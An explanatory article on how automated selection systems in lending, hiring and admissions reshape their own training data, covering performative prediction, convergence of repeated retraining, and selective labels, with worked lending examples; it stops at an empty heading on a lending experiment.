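# Automated selection in hiring, lending and admissions: how decisions change the data that systems learn from

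## How a selection system changes its own training data

A selection system is a statistical model or AI agent whose output decides, or nearly decides, who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and employers use them to score CVs, online games and recorded interviews. Most of them learn from records of earlier borrowers or employees. An analyst notes each person's outcome and fits a model that predicts the same kind of outcome for new applicants.

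Selection systems learn from records that depend on earlier decisions. A bank learns whether a person repays only if it lends to them. Applicants work out, or guess, what the system rewards and adjust to it. The terms of a loan can also affect whether the borrower repays it. A model in use therefore shapes the data that will train its successor. Much of the research on this problem is called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where an utterance such as "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one.

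### The training cycle

Take a bank that makes personal loans. For each past borrower it holds features (income, debts, credit history) and an outcome, repaid or defaulted. The model turns the features into a predicted probability of repayment, and the bank lends to everyone above some cutoff. Months or years later the new loans run their course, the bank adds them to its records, and an analyst fits a new model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, break one round of this into five steps:

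1. The decision-maker publishes a model.
2. The population responds, which settles the features and outcomes of the people who now face the model.
3. The decision-maker sees the features of every applicant.
4. The decision-maker scores each applicant and accepts those at or above a threshold.
5. The decision-maker sees the outcomes of the accepted applicants only.

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced under the previous one. Mathematicians can prove that, under certain conditions, successive models converge.

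Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish between prediction, decision and outcome in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A 30% chance of default is a prediction, refusing the loan is a decision, and default is an outcome. They argue that deploying a prediction system amounts to a change of policy, so its accuracy on old records is a poor guide to how it will affect the people it scores. Their examples of systems in use include the lender Upstart and the hiring platform pymetrics.

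### What autonomy means here

A selection system is more autonomous when more of its feedback loop runs without a person. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call a system fully automated when the decision depends only on the prediction, usually through a simple threshold. For example, an employer may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before a human recruiter can review it, according to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

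The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on conversations with over 30 employers and concludes that many of those using automated recruitment are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Key findings* add that some employers call a tool "decision support" when it may be making the decision, and that the tension between speed and human attention was most noticeable when candidates were rejected. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every score is not meaningfully involved. The law firm Kingsley Napley interprets the regulator's position to mean that a decision counts as automated if the human cannot genuinely influence it.

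The ICO excludes automatic rejections based on yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether a candidate has the right to work in the UK, because a fixed rule involves no evaluation of the candidate. Excluding them also makes sense when studying feedback. A kill question leaves no record of how rejected candidates would have performed, but the rule isn't updated from the remaining records, so feedback can't entrench errors in it.

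The employers in the ICO's work volunteered, and the ICO conducted no audit, so its findings give no reliable share for the economy as a whole. Surveys do give shares, but their quality varies. MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé services, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, and 65% said AI rejects some candidates before any human review. Such answers could be too high or too low if employers misjudge how much their own staff intervene, as the ICO found. In lending, Upstart (2026), whose AI models assess and price loans for banks and investors, stated in a quarterly filing that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 involved no human intervention by the company. That figure covers only loans made, so it excludes refusals, which are where the missing data arise.

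Retraining can be automatic as well. Upstart (2025) said on an earnings call that its training data included more than 98 million repayment events, and that about 105,000 more repayments fell due each day. That flow could feed new models almost continuously. By contrast, *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes a firm called Moonshot that had at least 15 models and updated them irregularly, relying instead on what the study calls assumptions about borrower "psychology".

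An employer can use a language-model agent to read applications or hold interviews by giving it written instructions, without ever training it on past hires. Bad hires then don't correct the agent's later decisions unless someone rewrites the instructions, though applicants can still adapt to the agent. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports a survey of nearly 1,400 workers in which 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview directly.

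### Missing outcomes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans of the same size, and the lender sorts them into two bands by credit history. Band A has 600 applicants, of whom 90% would repay. Band B has 400, of whom 80% would repay. The lender's model estimates the repayment rate correctly for A but as 60% for B, perhaps because the old records held few such borrowers. The lender's cutoff is 70%, so it lends to everyone in A and no one in B.

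When the loans come due, 540 of the 600 borrowers in A have repaid, which is the 90% the model predicted. The new records contain nothing about B, so the retrained model still estimates 60% for B and the lender refuses B again. In each round, the lender turns away 320 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 80 who would not. More data will not help, because all of it comes from A. The model also looks perfectly calibrated in every check the lender can run on its own loans.

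An error in the other direction would not last. If the model had estimated B's repayment rate at 80% when it was actually 60%, the lender would have made the 400 loans, seen 160 of them default and lowered its estimate. Excessive pessimism about a group can persist because the lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for accepted applicants.

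The gaps in real records are large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) combines 2012 application data from LendingClub, a US online lender, covering 53,367 issued loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejections, so repayment is known for about 14% of cases. The loan amount is also recorded differently for the two groups. For rejected applications it is the amount requested, whereas for issued loans it can be a smaller amount set by the credit department. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) uses records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. That 4.2% default rate is a poor guide to the other 5,780 applications, because the bank rejected the people it judged most likely to default. In hiring, the share of applicants with known outcomes can be even smaller. One company in the ICO's findings receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, so only about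 1% of its applicants can generate a record of job performance.

These effects don't require applicants to change their behavior. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, with a fixed population, retraining once on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the one complete data would give as any permitted model can be.

The obvious remedy is exploration, which means accepting some applicants the current model would reject so as to learn their outcomes. Fifty loans to randomly chosen members of band B would probably expose the mistake, since about 40 would be repaid and the model predicted 30. In June 2026, Upstart held $540.3 million of what it calls R&D loans, made primarily to test its models on new products and borrower segments and to help it find the right prices. The category is broader than exploration, but it gives some idea of what a lender will spend on information. In a letter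 to shareholders, Upstart (2026) also reported that a larger and more varied dataset had improved its model's accuracy over 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won. Upstart was describing its own product, but the direction of the result is consistent with the two-band example.

### Applicants' responses

Now suppose 100 people in band B make themselves look like band A without becoming better able to repay, perhaps by opening extra credit lines, a tactic Pagan and colleagues mention. The lender accepts them. If they repay at B's usual rate of 80%, they add 80 repayments to A's 540, and the observed repayment rate in A drops to 620 of 700, or 88.6%.

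This is gaming, a change that raises the score without affecting the true outcome. Here it benefits the lender, because the borrowers' 80% repayment rate is well above the cutoff. But the lender records their 80 repayments as evidence about A, when they could have corrected its estimate for B. Its estimate for A falls slightly, and its estimate for B stays at 60%.

If the same 100 people had paid off debts and begun repaying at 90%, 630 of the 700 would have repaid and A's rate would not have changed. That would be improvement, which raises both the score and the true outcome. Pagan and colleagues give a parallel example from admissions, where a published rule may lead students to prepare better for college or merely to drill for the entrance test. They also note that the literature often doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

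A lender would struggle to spot the gaming from repayment figures alone. With 700 borrowers, chance by itself typically moves the observed rate by about 1.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.4-point fall in the example. The economy also moves the rate. Upstart estimated that in June 2026 economic conditions were adding roughly 50% to the risk on its unsecured personal loans, relative to its baseline. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) separate such outside shifts from those the model itself causes, but the two are hard to tell apart in a lender's actual loan data.

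Lenders do sometimes learn of gaming by other means. In the Kenyan study, a data scientist at a large bank said that customers realised an active account raised their borrowing limit and changed their behaviour accordingly. The bank responded by adding other features to its model, to limit how far account activity could raise the limit, and by basing 85% of the final score on the credit reference bureau's score and 15% on its own.

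Some people respond by not applying. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which about 38% of candidates had abandoned an application over an AI interview, and a further 12% said they would do so if an employer demanded one. These self-reported figures don't show whether the people who withdrew would have been better or worse employees than those who stayed. If the 300 remaining applicants in band B gave up after repeated refusals, the lender would no longer receive even their features, and could not make trial loans to find out that it was wrong. Pagan and colleagues warn that a group can disappear from the candidate pool in this way.

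### Decisions that alter outcomes

Suppose the lender stops refusing the original 400 applicants in band B and offers them loans at a much higher interest rate, priced for a 60% chance of repayment. If the larger monthly payments reduce the repayment rate from the 80% expected at the ordinary interest rate to 60%, then 240 people repay instead of 320, and the higher interest rate has caused 80 defaults. The lender sees the 60% repayment rate that its model predicted, so retraining doesn't change the estimate.

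This effect of a prediction or decision on the outcome being predicted is called outcome performativity. The lender now has complete repayment records for B but is still wrong about how B would repay on ordinary terms. The result depends on the size of the effect. If the high rate had cut repayment only to 70%, the next model would have raised its estimate to 70%, the lender could have charged less, and repayment would probably have risen again.

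Fybish and Susnjak call the interest-rate case a self-fulfilling prophecy, while Kehrenberg and colleagues say that the model ends up underestimating the risk of default. Either can happen, depending on the original estimate. The extra defaults make the estimate accurate if it was too high, as in band B, but too low if it was right for the old terms. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that predicting default separately for each interest rate might solve the problem. This would require the lender to have charged similar people different rates, so a lender that always gives band B the high rate would not have the data to do it.

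Decisions can also prevent the outcome a system predicted. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the prediction looks wrong. An analyst who retrained the system on those records without noting who had received help could conclude that the pupils had never been at risk.

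### Which links the evidence can reach

No single method observes the whole circuit in a working system, mainly because outcomes for rejected applicants do not exist unless someone accepts them.

| Kind of evidence | What it can observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Every link, under stated assumptions | Whether real lenders and applicants meet the assumptions |
| Simulations | Many rounds, including outcomes for the rejected | Whether people behave as the programmer supposed |
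| Field experiments | Outcomes for people the usual rule would refuse, or the effect of different terms | What happens after several rounds of retraining |
| Platform data and surveys | Who applies, withdraws or rewrites an application | Often, whether the true outcome changed as well |
| Experiments on language models | How a score changes when only the text changes | Job performance |
| Audits of hiring systems | Scores and selection rates across groups | How rejected candidates would have performed |
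| Lending and admissions records | Decisions over years, with outcomes for the accepted | Outcomes for the rejected, and often the cause of a shift |

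## When repeated retraining settles down

If a bank keeps retraining its model, the successive versions may converge, swing back and forth or drift without limit. Which happens depends mainly on how strongly the population reacts to each new model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the standard theory in *Performative Prediction* (2021), a revised version of the 2020 paper that founded the field. They assume that the institution sees everyone's outcome, which makes the problem easier than the one lenders and employers face.

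### Stable and optimal models

The symbol θ stands for a model, meaning the list of numbers that defines it, such as the weights a credit score puts on income and debts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population of features and outcomes that results when the institution uses θ. For a bank, D(θ) includes people who opened extra credit lines because θ gives higher scores to people who have them, and people who defaulted because θ led to a high interest rate. The map combines the effects of all such mechanisms without separating them. The bank doesn't know the map and sees only one population each time it deploys a model.

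A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly θ predicts for a person z, for example by the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the population it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the predictions and once in the population. In ordinary machine learning the population is fixed, so changing the model changes only the predictions.

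A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the population D(θ) that it produces, so an analyst who retrains it on data from that population gets the same model back.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, point out that existing data are enough to check stability but not optimality. A bank can check stability by fitting a new model to the data it already has and seeing whether it does better. But those data come from the population under the current model and generally don't reveal how people would behave under another. They also note that the map is memoryless, meaning that deploying the same model twice must produce the same population both times. The theory therefore doesn't cover a recession between the two deployments.

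### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a simplified lender. Each applicant has either a good credit history (X = +1) or a bad one (X = −1). The model predicts a repayment probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is how much credit history matters by itself and ε is how much the prediction changes the outcome. For this lender, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

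An analyst with data from before any model was in use would choose the static model, θ = μ = 0.20. It predicts that 70% of people with good histories will repay, but once the lender uses it, 72% do. Repeated refitting gives 0.22, then 0.222, and converges to the stable model, μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

The performative risk has two parts. One is the variance of the outcome itself, which no prediction can remove, and the other is the squared error of the predicted probability:

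PR(θ) = [¼ − (μ + εθ)²] + (μ + εθ − θ)² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.8θ²

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, good history | Actual repayment, good history | Risk from chance | Risk from wrong probabilities | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2016 | 0.0004 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 | 0 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.1994 | 0.0006 | 0.2000 |

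Only the stable model predicts the right probabilities. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but it has the lowest risk because they push actual repayment rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting current data better) from steering (changing the population so that it is easier to predict). Suppose the lender switches from the stable model to the optimal one. The new model's loss on the existing population is 0.0008 higher, but the population then changes in response, which lowers the loss by 0.0014. Retraining doesn't find the optimal model because an analyst who only refits to current data sees the initial increase in loss but not the larger decrease that would follow.

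### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- **Strong convexity (γ).** For every person in the data, the loss curves upward in θ at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. Each dataset then has a single best model, and moving away from it has a definite cost.
- **Joint smoothness (β).** The gradient of the loss, which shows the analyst which way to adjust θ and how urgently, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ.
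- **Sensitivity (ε).** The populations D(θ) and D(θ′) differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to rearrange one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining from any starting point converges to a unique stable model.

To see why, imagine two banks that face the same distribution map but start with different models, θ and θ′, a distance d apart. Each deploys its model, collects data and retrains, producing new models G(θ) and G(θ′) a distance r apart.

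1. By sensitivity, the two banks' populations differ by at most εd.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given model therefore differs between the two populations by at most βεd.
3. G(θ′) is the best model for its own bank's population, so the average gradient there is zero. (The full proof also covers best models at the edge of the permitted range.) On the other bank's population, the gradient at G(θ′) is then at most βεd.
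4. By strong convexity, the gradient on that other population, at a distance r from its best model G(θ), is at least γr.

So γr is at most βεd, which means r is at most (εβ/γ)d. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two banks' models closer together. If one bank already has the stable model, retraining leaves that model unchanged and moves the other bank's model toward it. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a stable model exists.

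For the coin, β and γ are equal, so the factor is ε = 0.1 and each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining error. Convergence is much slower when the factor is near 1. Cutting the error a thousandfold can take 10 rounds at a factor of 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99. At 0.9, a lender that waits a year for loans to mature before each retraining could need 66 years.

In practice, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, analysts stop retraining once the updates fall below a threshold. They may stop too early when the factor is near 1. With a factor of 0.99, a model may change by only 0.001 in a round and still be about 0.1 from the stable model.

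The theorem also assumes that each population is fully known. For models trained on samples, Perdomo and colleagues need ε to be below half the original threshold, and they show only that the models end up within some distance δ of the stable one. The required sample size grows as (1/δ)ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. With ten features, halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. This requirement is a limit of their proof, and other methods need much smaller samples.

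### Retraining that never converges

Perdomo and colleagues also show that their conditions are tight, by building a failure for each one they drop.

Without strong convexity, repeated retraining may never settle. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ for some positive ε. If the deployed θ is positive, outcomes are positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Once the institution deploys −1, outcomes turn negative and the best model is +1. Retraining then alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. The alternation occurs because the loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

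A loss with a sharp kink can also keep repeated retraining from settling, even if the loss is strongly convex. In one counterexample, which uses a version of the hinge loss common in classification, the model jumps back and forth between 2 and −1/(2ε).

The sensitivity condition is the one most likely to matter to a lender. Let the loss be squared error and the outcome be 1 + εθ, so that γ/β = 1. Starting from zero, retraining gives:

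- with ε = 0.5, the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2;
- with ε = 1, the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no stable model at all;
- with ε = 2, the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving ever further from the stable model at −1.

Above the threshold, retraining can fail, but a stable model often still exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the permitted models form a bounded, closed and convex set, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite.

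In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a stable model is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, given a small enough tolerance for error. They consider an efficient algorithm for either problem unlikely. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a population that shifts linearly with the model, so a cleverer retraining schedule wouldn't remove the difficulty.

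An analyst could try to get back below the threshold by adding a penalty on large values of θ, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points. The penalty changes the problem, and a model that is stable for the new problem may be of little use for the original.

### What a stable model is worth

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. In the coin example, with θ restricted to between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.2 and the actual gap is 0.028.

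The reassurance is limited, because L can be large. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a one-dimensional version, the loss is −θz + ½θ² and everyone's z equals 0.75θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to zero, as the theorem guarantees.

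But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. At every step the analyst picks the model with the lowest loss on the current data, and the loss after deployment goes up. If θ can range from −1 to 1, the final model's performative risk is 0.25 higher than that of the best available model. With a range from −10 to 10, it is 25 higher. The distance bound gives no useful limit, since for the smaller range it is 1.5 and every permitted model is already within 1 of the stable one.

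Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their views. They argue that an institution can reach the optimum only by anticipating how the population will respond. One of their methods estimates the distribution map and then minimises the risk that the estimate implies. They also prove that the performative risk is convex, which makes the search for the optimum manageable, if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the population under a blend of two models is no harder to predict than a blend of the two models' populations. This limit on ε is half the threshold for convergence. Between the two thresholds, retraining is sure to converge but may converge to the worst model.

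Calibration doesn't rule this out either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies predictions that affect outcomes but not features. Perdomo proves that an institution can always find calibrated predictions efficiently if it may randomise, however abruptly people respond. He also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, such predictions can be made stable.

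He then gives a case where they are as bad as predictions can be. The true probability is 0.01 above the prediction if the prediction is at most ½, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between ½ and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has a risk of about ¼, the maximum. Predicting 0 or 1 would give a risk of 0.01.

Those two optimal predictions lead to different outcomes for applicants. If the outcome is repayment, predicting 0 produces a population in which 1% of people repay, and predicting 1 produces one in which 99% do. The performative risk is 0.01 in both cases because it measures the institution's prediction error. Neither stability nor optimality depends on whether applicants are better off or whether groups receive equal treatment. The effect is smaller in the coin example, where moving from the static to the optimal model lowers repayment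 among people with bad histories from 28% to 27.5%. That fall is part of how the lender's predictions improve.

If an institution chooses a loss that reflects the outcome it wants, retraining can't help it reach that outcome. Perdomo mentions the loss −y, which is lower when more people repay. The repayments in any fixed dataset have already happened, so every model has the same loss on that dataset and counts as stable. To improve outcomes, the institution has to look for an optimal model instead.

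### Cutoffs

Cutoffs in selection systems can break the sensitivity condition. If a lender's cutoff is 70%, a change in someone's predicted chance of repaying from 69.9% to 70.1% turns a refusal into a loan. If the decision affects the outcome, the outcome also changes abruptly.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff received extra help. The likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo conclude that cutoffs make the distribution map discontinuous, so no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity condition.

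This is right about one person's outcome as that person's prediction changes, but too strong as a claim about whole populations. If applicants' scores are spread out smoothly, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the population changes only a little. The population may still be highly sensitive to the model when many applicants score near the cutoff. It jumps when a large group shares one score, as the 400 people in band B did in the earlier lending example.

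The result then depends on whether the decision confirms the prediction or undoes it. Suppose the lender charges band B the ordinary interest rate if it predicts at least 70% repayment and a higher rate otherwise. As before, 80% repay at the ordinary rate and 60% at the higher one. A lender that starts with an estimate of 75% charges the ordinary rate, sees 80% repay and stays at that rate. A lender that starts at 65% charges the higher rate and settles at an estimate of 60%, which is the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier. Retraining converges in a single round despite the jump, but there are now two stable models, and the starting estimate determines which one the lender reaches. With squared loss, the risk is 0.16 at the ordinary rate and 0.24 at the higher one.

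When decisions based on a prediction make it false, there may be no stable model. An extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues can be read as a school where every pupil gets the same predicted chance of graduating. If that chance is below ½, the school helps the pupils and they all graduate. If it is ½ or more, the school does nothing and they all fail. A model retrained each year on the latest results alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and is wrong about every pupil every year. The optimal prediction is ½, with a risk of ¼.

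In a nearly identical example, Farina and Perdomo show that the oscillation dies down if the analyst retrains on all the data collected so far. For the school, the predictions then run 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. A bank that adds new loans to its old records and refits its model to all of them already does something similar.

### What later work relaxes

The original theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the model's parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) measure how sensitive the data is to changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is.

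In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far populations shift, one that is finite only if every type of person who appears under one model can also appear under another. Their guarantee is also weaker when the set of possible prediction functions is not convex, because retraining then converges only to the neighbourhood of a stable model. In their main example, the system rejects people with a probability that depends on their score, and rejected people redraw some of their features. This probability varies smoothly with the score, so the example does not address the problem of hard cutoffs, where the probability of rejection jumps.

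Applicants may take years to learn what a lender rewards. Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) in which each round's population is a weighted average of the previous population and the one the deployed model would eventually produce. They also describe a 2026 model by Lee and Zrnic in which part of the population shifts for reasons unrelated to the deployed model. Both models still assume that at least part of the population responds smoothly.

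Farina and Perdomo drop every assumption about how the population responds. In their setup, an institution keeps a collection of models and picks one at random for each prediction. The collection is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the collection does on the data the collection produces.

They prove that many standard learning methods yield such a collection automatically. The methods need only have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds their average loss is at most negligibly higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data meets this condition if the loss is strongly convex. The result holds even if the population responds after seeing each model, because the no-regret guarantee covers any sequence of data, including data that depends on the models.

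This stability is weaker than the original kind, because refitting any single model in the collection might still change that model. A lender using the method would also score identical applicants with different models, so one might get a loan while the other is refused. A stable collection may still be far from optimal, and Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the population would make it optimal.

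The number of deployments is a further obstacle. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, their basic method needs about a hundred times as many deployments for ten times the accuracy. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that needs only a roughly fixed number of extra deployments for each tenfold gain in accuracy. That number is proportional to the number of parameters. They prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case.

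They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the collection gives a single model that is stable in the original sense. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail. But they describe the early assumptions restricting how models influence people as "patently false in practice", so a lender may seldom be able to rely on this result.

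Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful about strong feedback. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, and b times the current prediction. His example is a video platform, where people watch a video for longer if the platform predicts that they will and displays it prominently.

Suppose a video's own quality is worth one minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5 minutes (b = 1.5). Plain retraining predicts 1 minute, then 2.5, then 4.75, and keeps growing. If the analyst adds a penalty on large predictions with a weight of 3, the predictions go from 0.25 to 0.34 and converge to 0.4. This is far too low, since people actually watch for 1.6 minutes. The ranking is still correct because every video's prediction is too low by the same factor.

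A correct ranking may be enough for an employer that interviews the ten highest-scoring candidates, but a lender that compares each prediction with a 70% cutoff also needs the predictions themselves to be accurate. The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong in every case. With the same penalty, a video worth 1 minute with no feedback would get a prediction of 0.25, while one worth 0.9 minutes with b = 1.5 would get 0.36 and rank above it.

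Hardt also shows that an analyst can estimate the strength of feedback from three successive models. In the coin example, starting from θ = 0, the models are 0, 0.20 and 0.22. The second change is a tenth of the first, so ε is 0.1, and the analyst can calculate the stable model without further retraining. The calculation fails if outcomes also shift between rounds for outside reasons, such as a recession.

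His results require every kind of applicant to keep appearing in the training data, though the share of each kind may change. A lender that refuses everyone in band B doesn't meet that condition.

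## Retraining when only accepted applicants have outcomes

The convergence theorem doesn't cover selective labels, which can send retraining to the wrong model even if applicants never react to it.

### The selective labels problem

Let X be an applicant's features, Y the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and O the decision (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). The lender's records contain X and O for everyone, but Y only where O = 1. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

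In a dataset of accepted cases, each type of applicant appears in proportion to its share of all applicants multiplied by its acceptance rate. If the lender decides only on the recorded features X, the repayment rate in the data is correct for any X that appears, but types the lender never accepts are missing. If the decision also depends on something outside the records, such as a loan officer's impression, the observed rates can be wrong too, because accepted people may be better risks than rejected people with the same X.

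Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. When one of these judges releases nearly every defendant, the people released are close to a random sample, and analysts can use their outcomes to test a model. A bank that applies one automated cutoff to every applicant has no such sample.

An outcome can be missing because nobody observed it or because it never occurred. A patient whom a doctor doesn't test still either has the disease or doesn't, but an applicant who is refused a loan neither repays it nor defaults on it. An analyst can at most estimate whether that applicant would have repaid, and the answer depends on the loan's terms, as it did for band B at the two interest rates.

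The two cases produce identical records, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) applies the same mathematics to both. In practice they call for different remedies. A college that rejects a student might still find the student's result in a national exam. If nobody made a loan, there is no repayment record to find, so a lender has to make some loans of that kind to learn whether they are repaid.

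### A population that never reacts

Valdrighi and colleagues use an example with two types of applicant to show how far wrong retraining can go. Type X = −1 makes up 90% of the population and type X = +1 the other 10%. Everyone would repay a loan. The model is a logistic regression with a single parameter θ between 0 and a maximum B. It converts the score θX into a repayment probability, and the lender accepts anyone whose probability is at least 50%, which means a score of at least zero.

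With complete data, the best permitted model is θ = 0. It predicts 50% for everyone, so the lender accepts everyone. Raising θ would improve the predictions for the 10% but worsen them for the 90%.

Suppose the lender instead starts with any θ above zero, however small. Type −1 now has a negative score, so the lender accepts only type +1, and all of those borrowers repay. A larger θ always fits these records better, so the next model is θ = B. If B is 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for type +1 and 0.7% for type −1. Its average loss is about 0.007 on the lender's own records but 4.5 on the full population, where θ = 0 would have a loss of 0.69.

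The population is fixed in this example, so the sensitivity ε is zero, and retraining on complete data would reach the right model in one round. Retraining only on accepted cases instead reaches the model furthest from the right one in one round and stays there. A lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would see every outcome and keep the right model.

The example is contrived. The model has no constant term, so it can't predict high repayment for both types, and even the best permitted model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for people who all repay. A more flexible model could fit everyone, but the analyst couldn't learn from the accepted cases what to predict for type −1.

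### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a repair that uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. It changes each round of retraining as follows:

1. **Bound the unseen probability.** For each rejected applicant, the analyst sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. With no other knowledge, these are 0 and 1.
2. **Work out the worst loss within those limits.** A candidate model's expected loss on an applicant is a straight-line function of the applicant's true chance of repayment, so it is highest at either l or u. The method uses a smooth formula that is always slightly above the higher of the two, which keeps the loss strongly convex.
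3. **Combine the two groups.** The analyst uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and the worst-case loss for rejected ones, and picks the model with the lowest total.

For logistic regression, one such update differs from the update that complete data would give by at most

κ = (R/γ) × average of (u − l) over all applicants, counting accepted applicants as zero

where R is the largest possible size of an applicant's feature vector and γ is the curvature of the loss. If the lender rejects 60% of applicants and the limits are 0.1 apart on average, the last term is 0.06. When the limits are always 0 and 1, it is simply the rejection rate.

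These errors build up over repeated rounds, but each round also shrinks the earlier ones by the factor εβ/γ from the convergence theorem. The model ends up within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the stable model, where κ is the largest value it takes over all models the lender might deploy. This distance is 2κ when the factor is 0.5 and 10κ when it is 0.9. The proof shows that the model stays within this distance, but not that it stops moving.

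In the two-type example, with limits of 0 and 1, the method gives θ = 0.105 instead of B. The smooth formula causes the remaining error, since the exact worst case would give zero. The result is close to the right model, but it predicts a 47% chance of repayment for type −1, so the lender still rejects 90% of applicants. Guaranteeing that a model is close to the right one therefore doesn't guarantee the right decisions. Slightly tighter limits would fix this example. If the lender knew that at least 12% of type −1 would repay, the method would choose θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

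The analyst can get tighter limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Let L be the most that the probability can change for each unit of difference in features. If accepted applicants with a credit score of 60 repay 80% of the time and L is 0.01 per point, then people with a score of 50 would repay between 70% and 90% of the time. The analyst repeats this for every type of accepted applicant and keeps the tightest limits. The analyst can also use records from earlier rounds, as long as the chance of repayment for given features doesn't depend on the model. If it does, the analyst has to widen the limits according to how much the model has changed since those rounds.

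### The lending experiment

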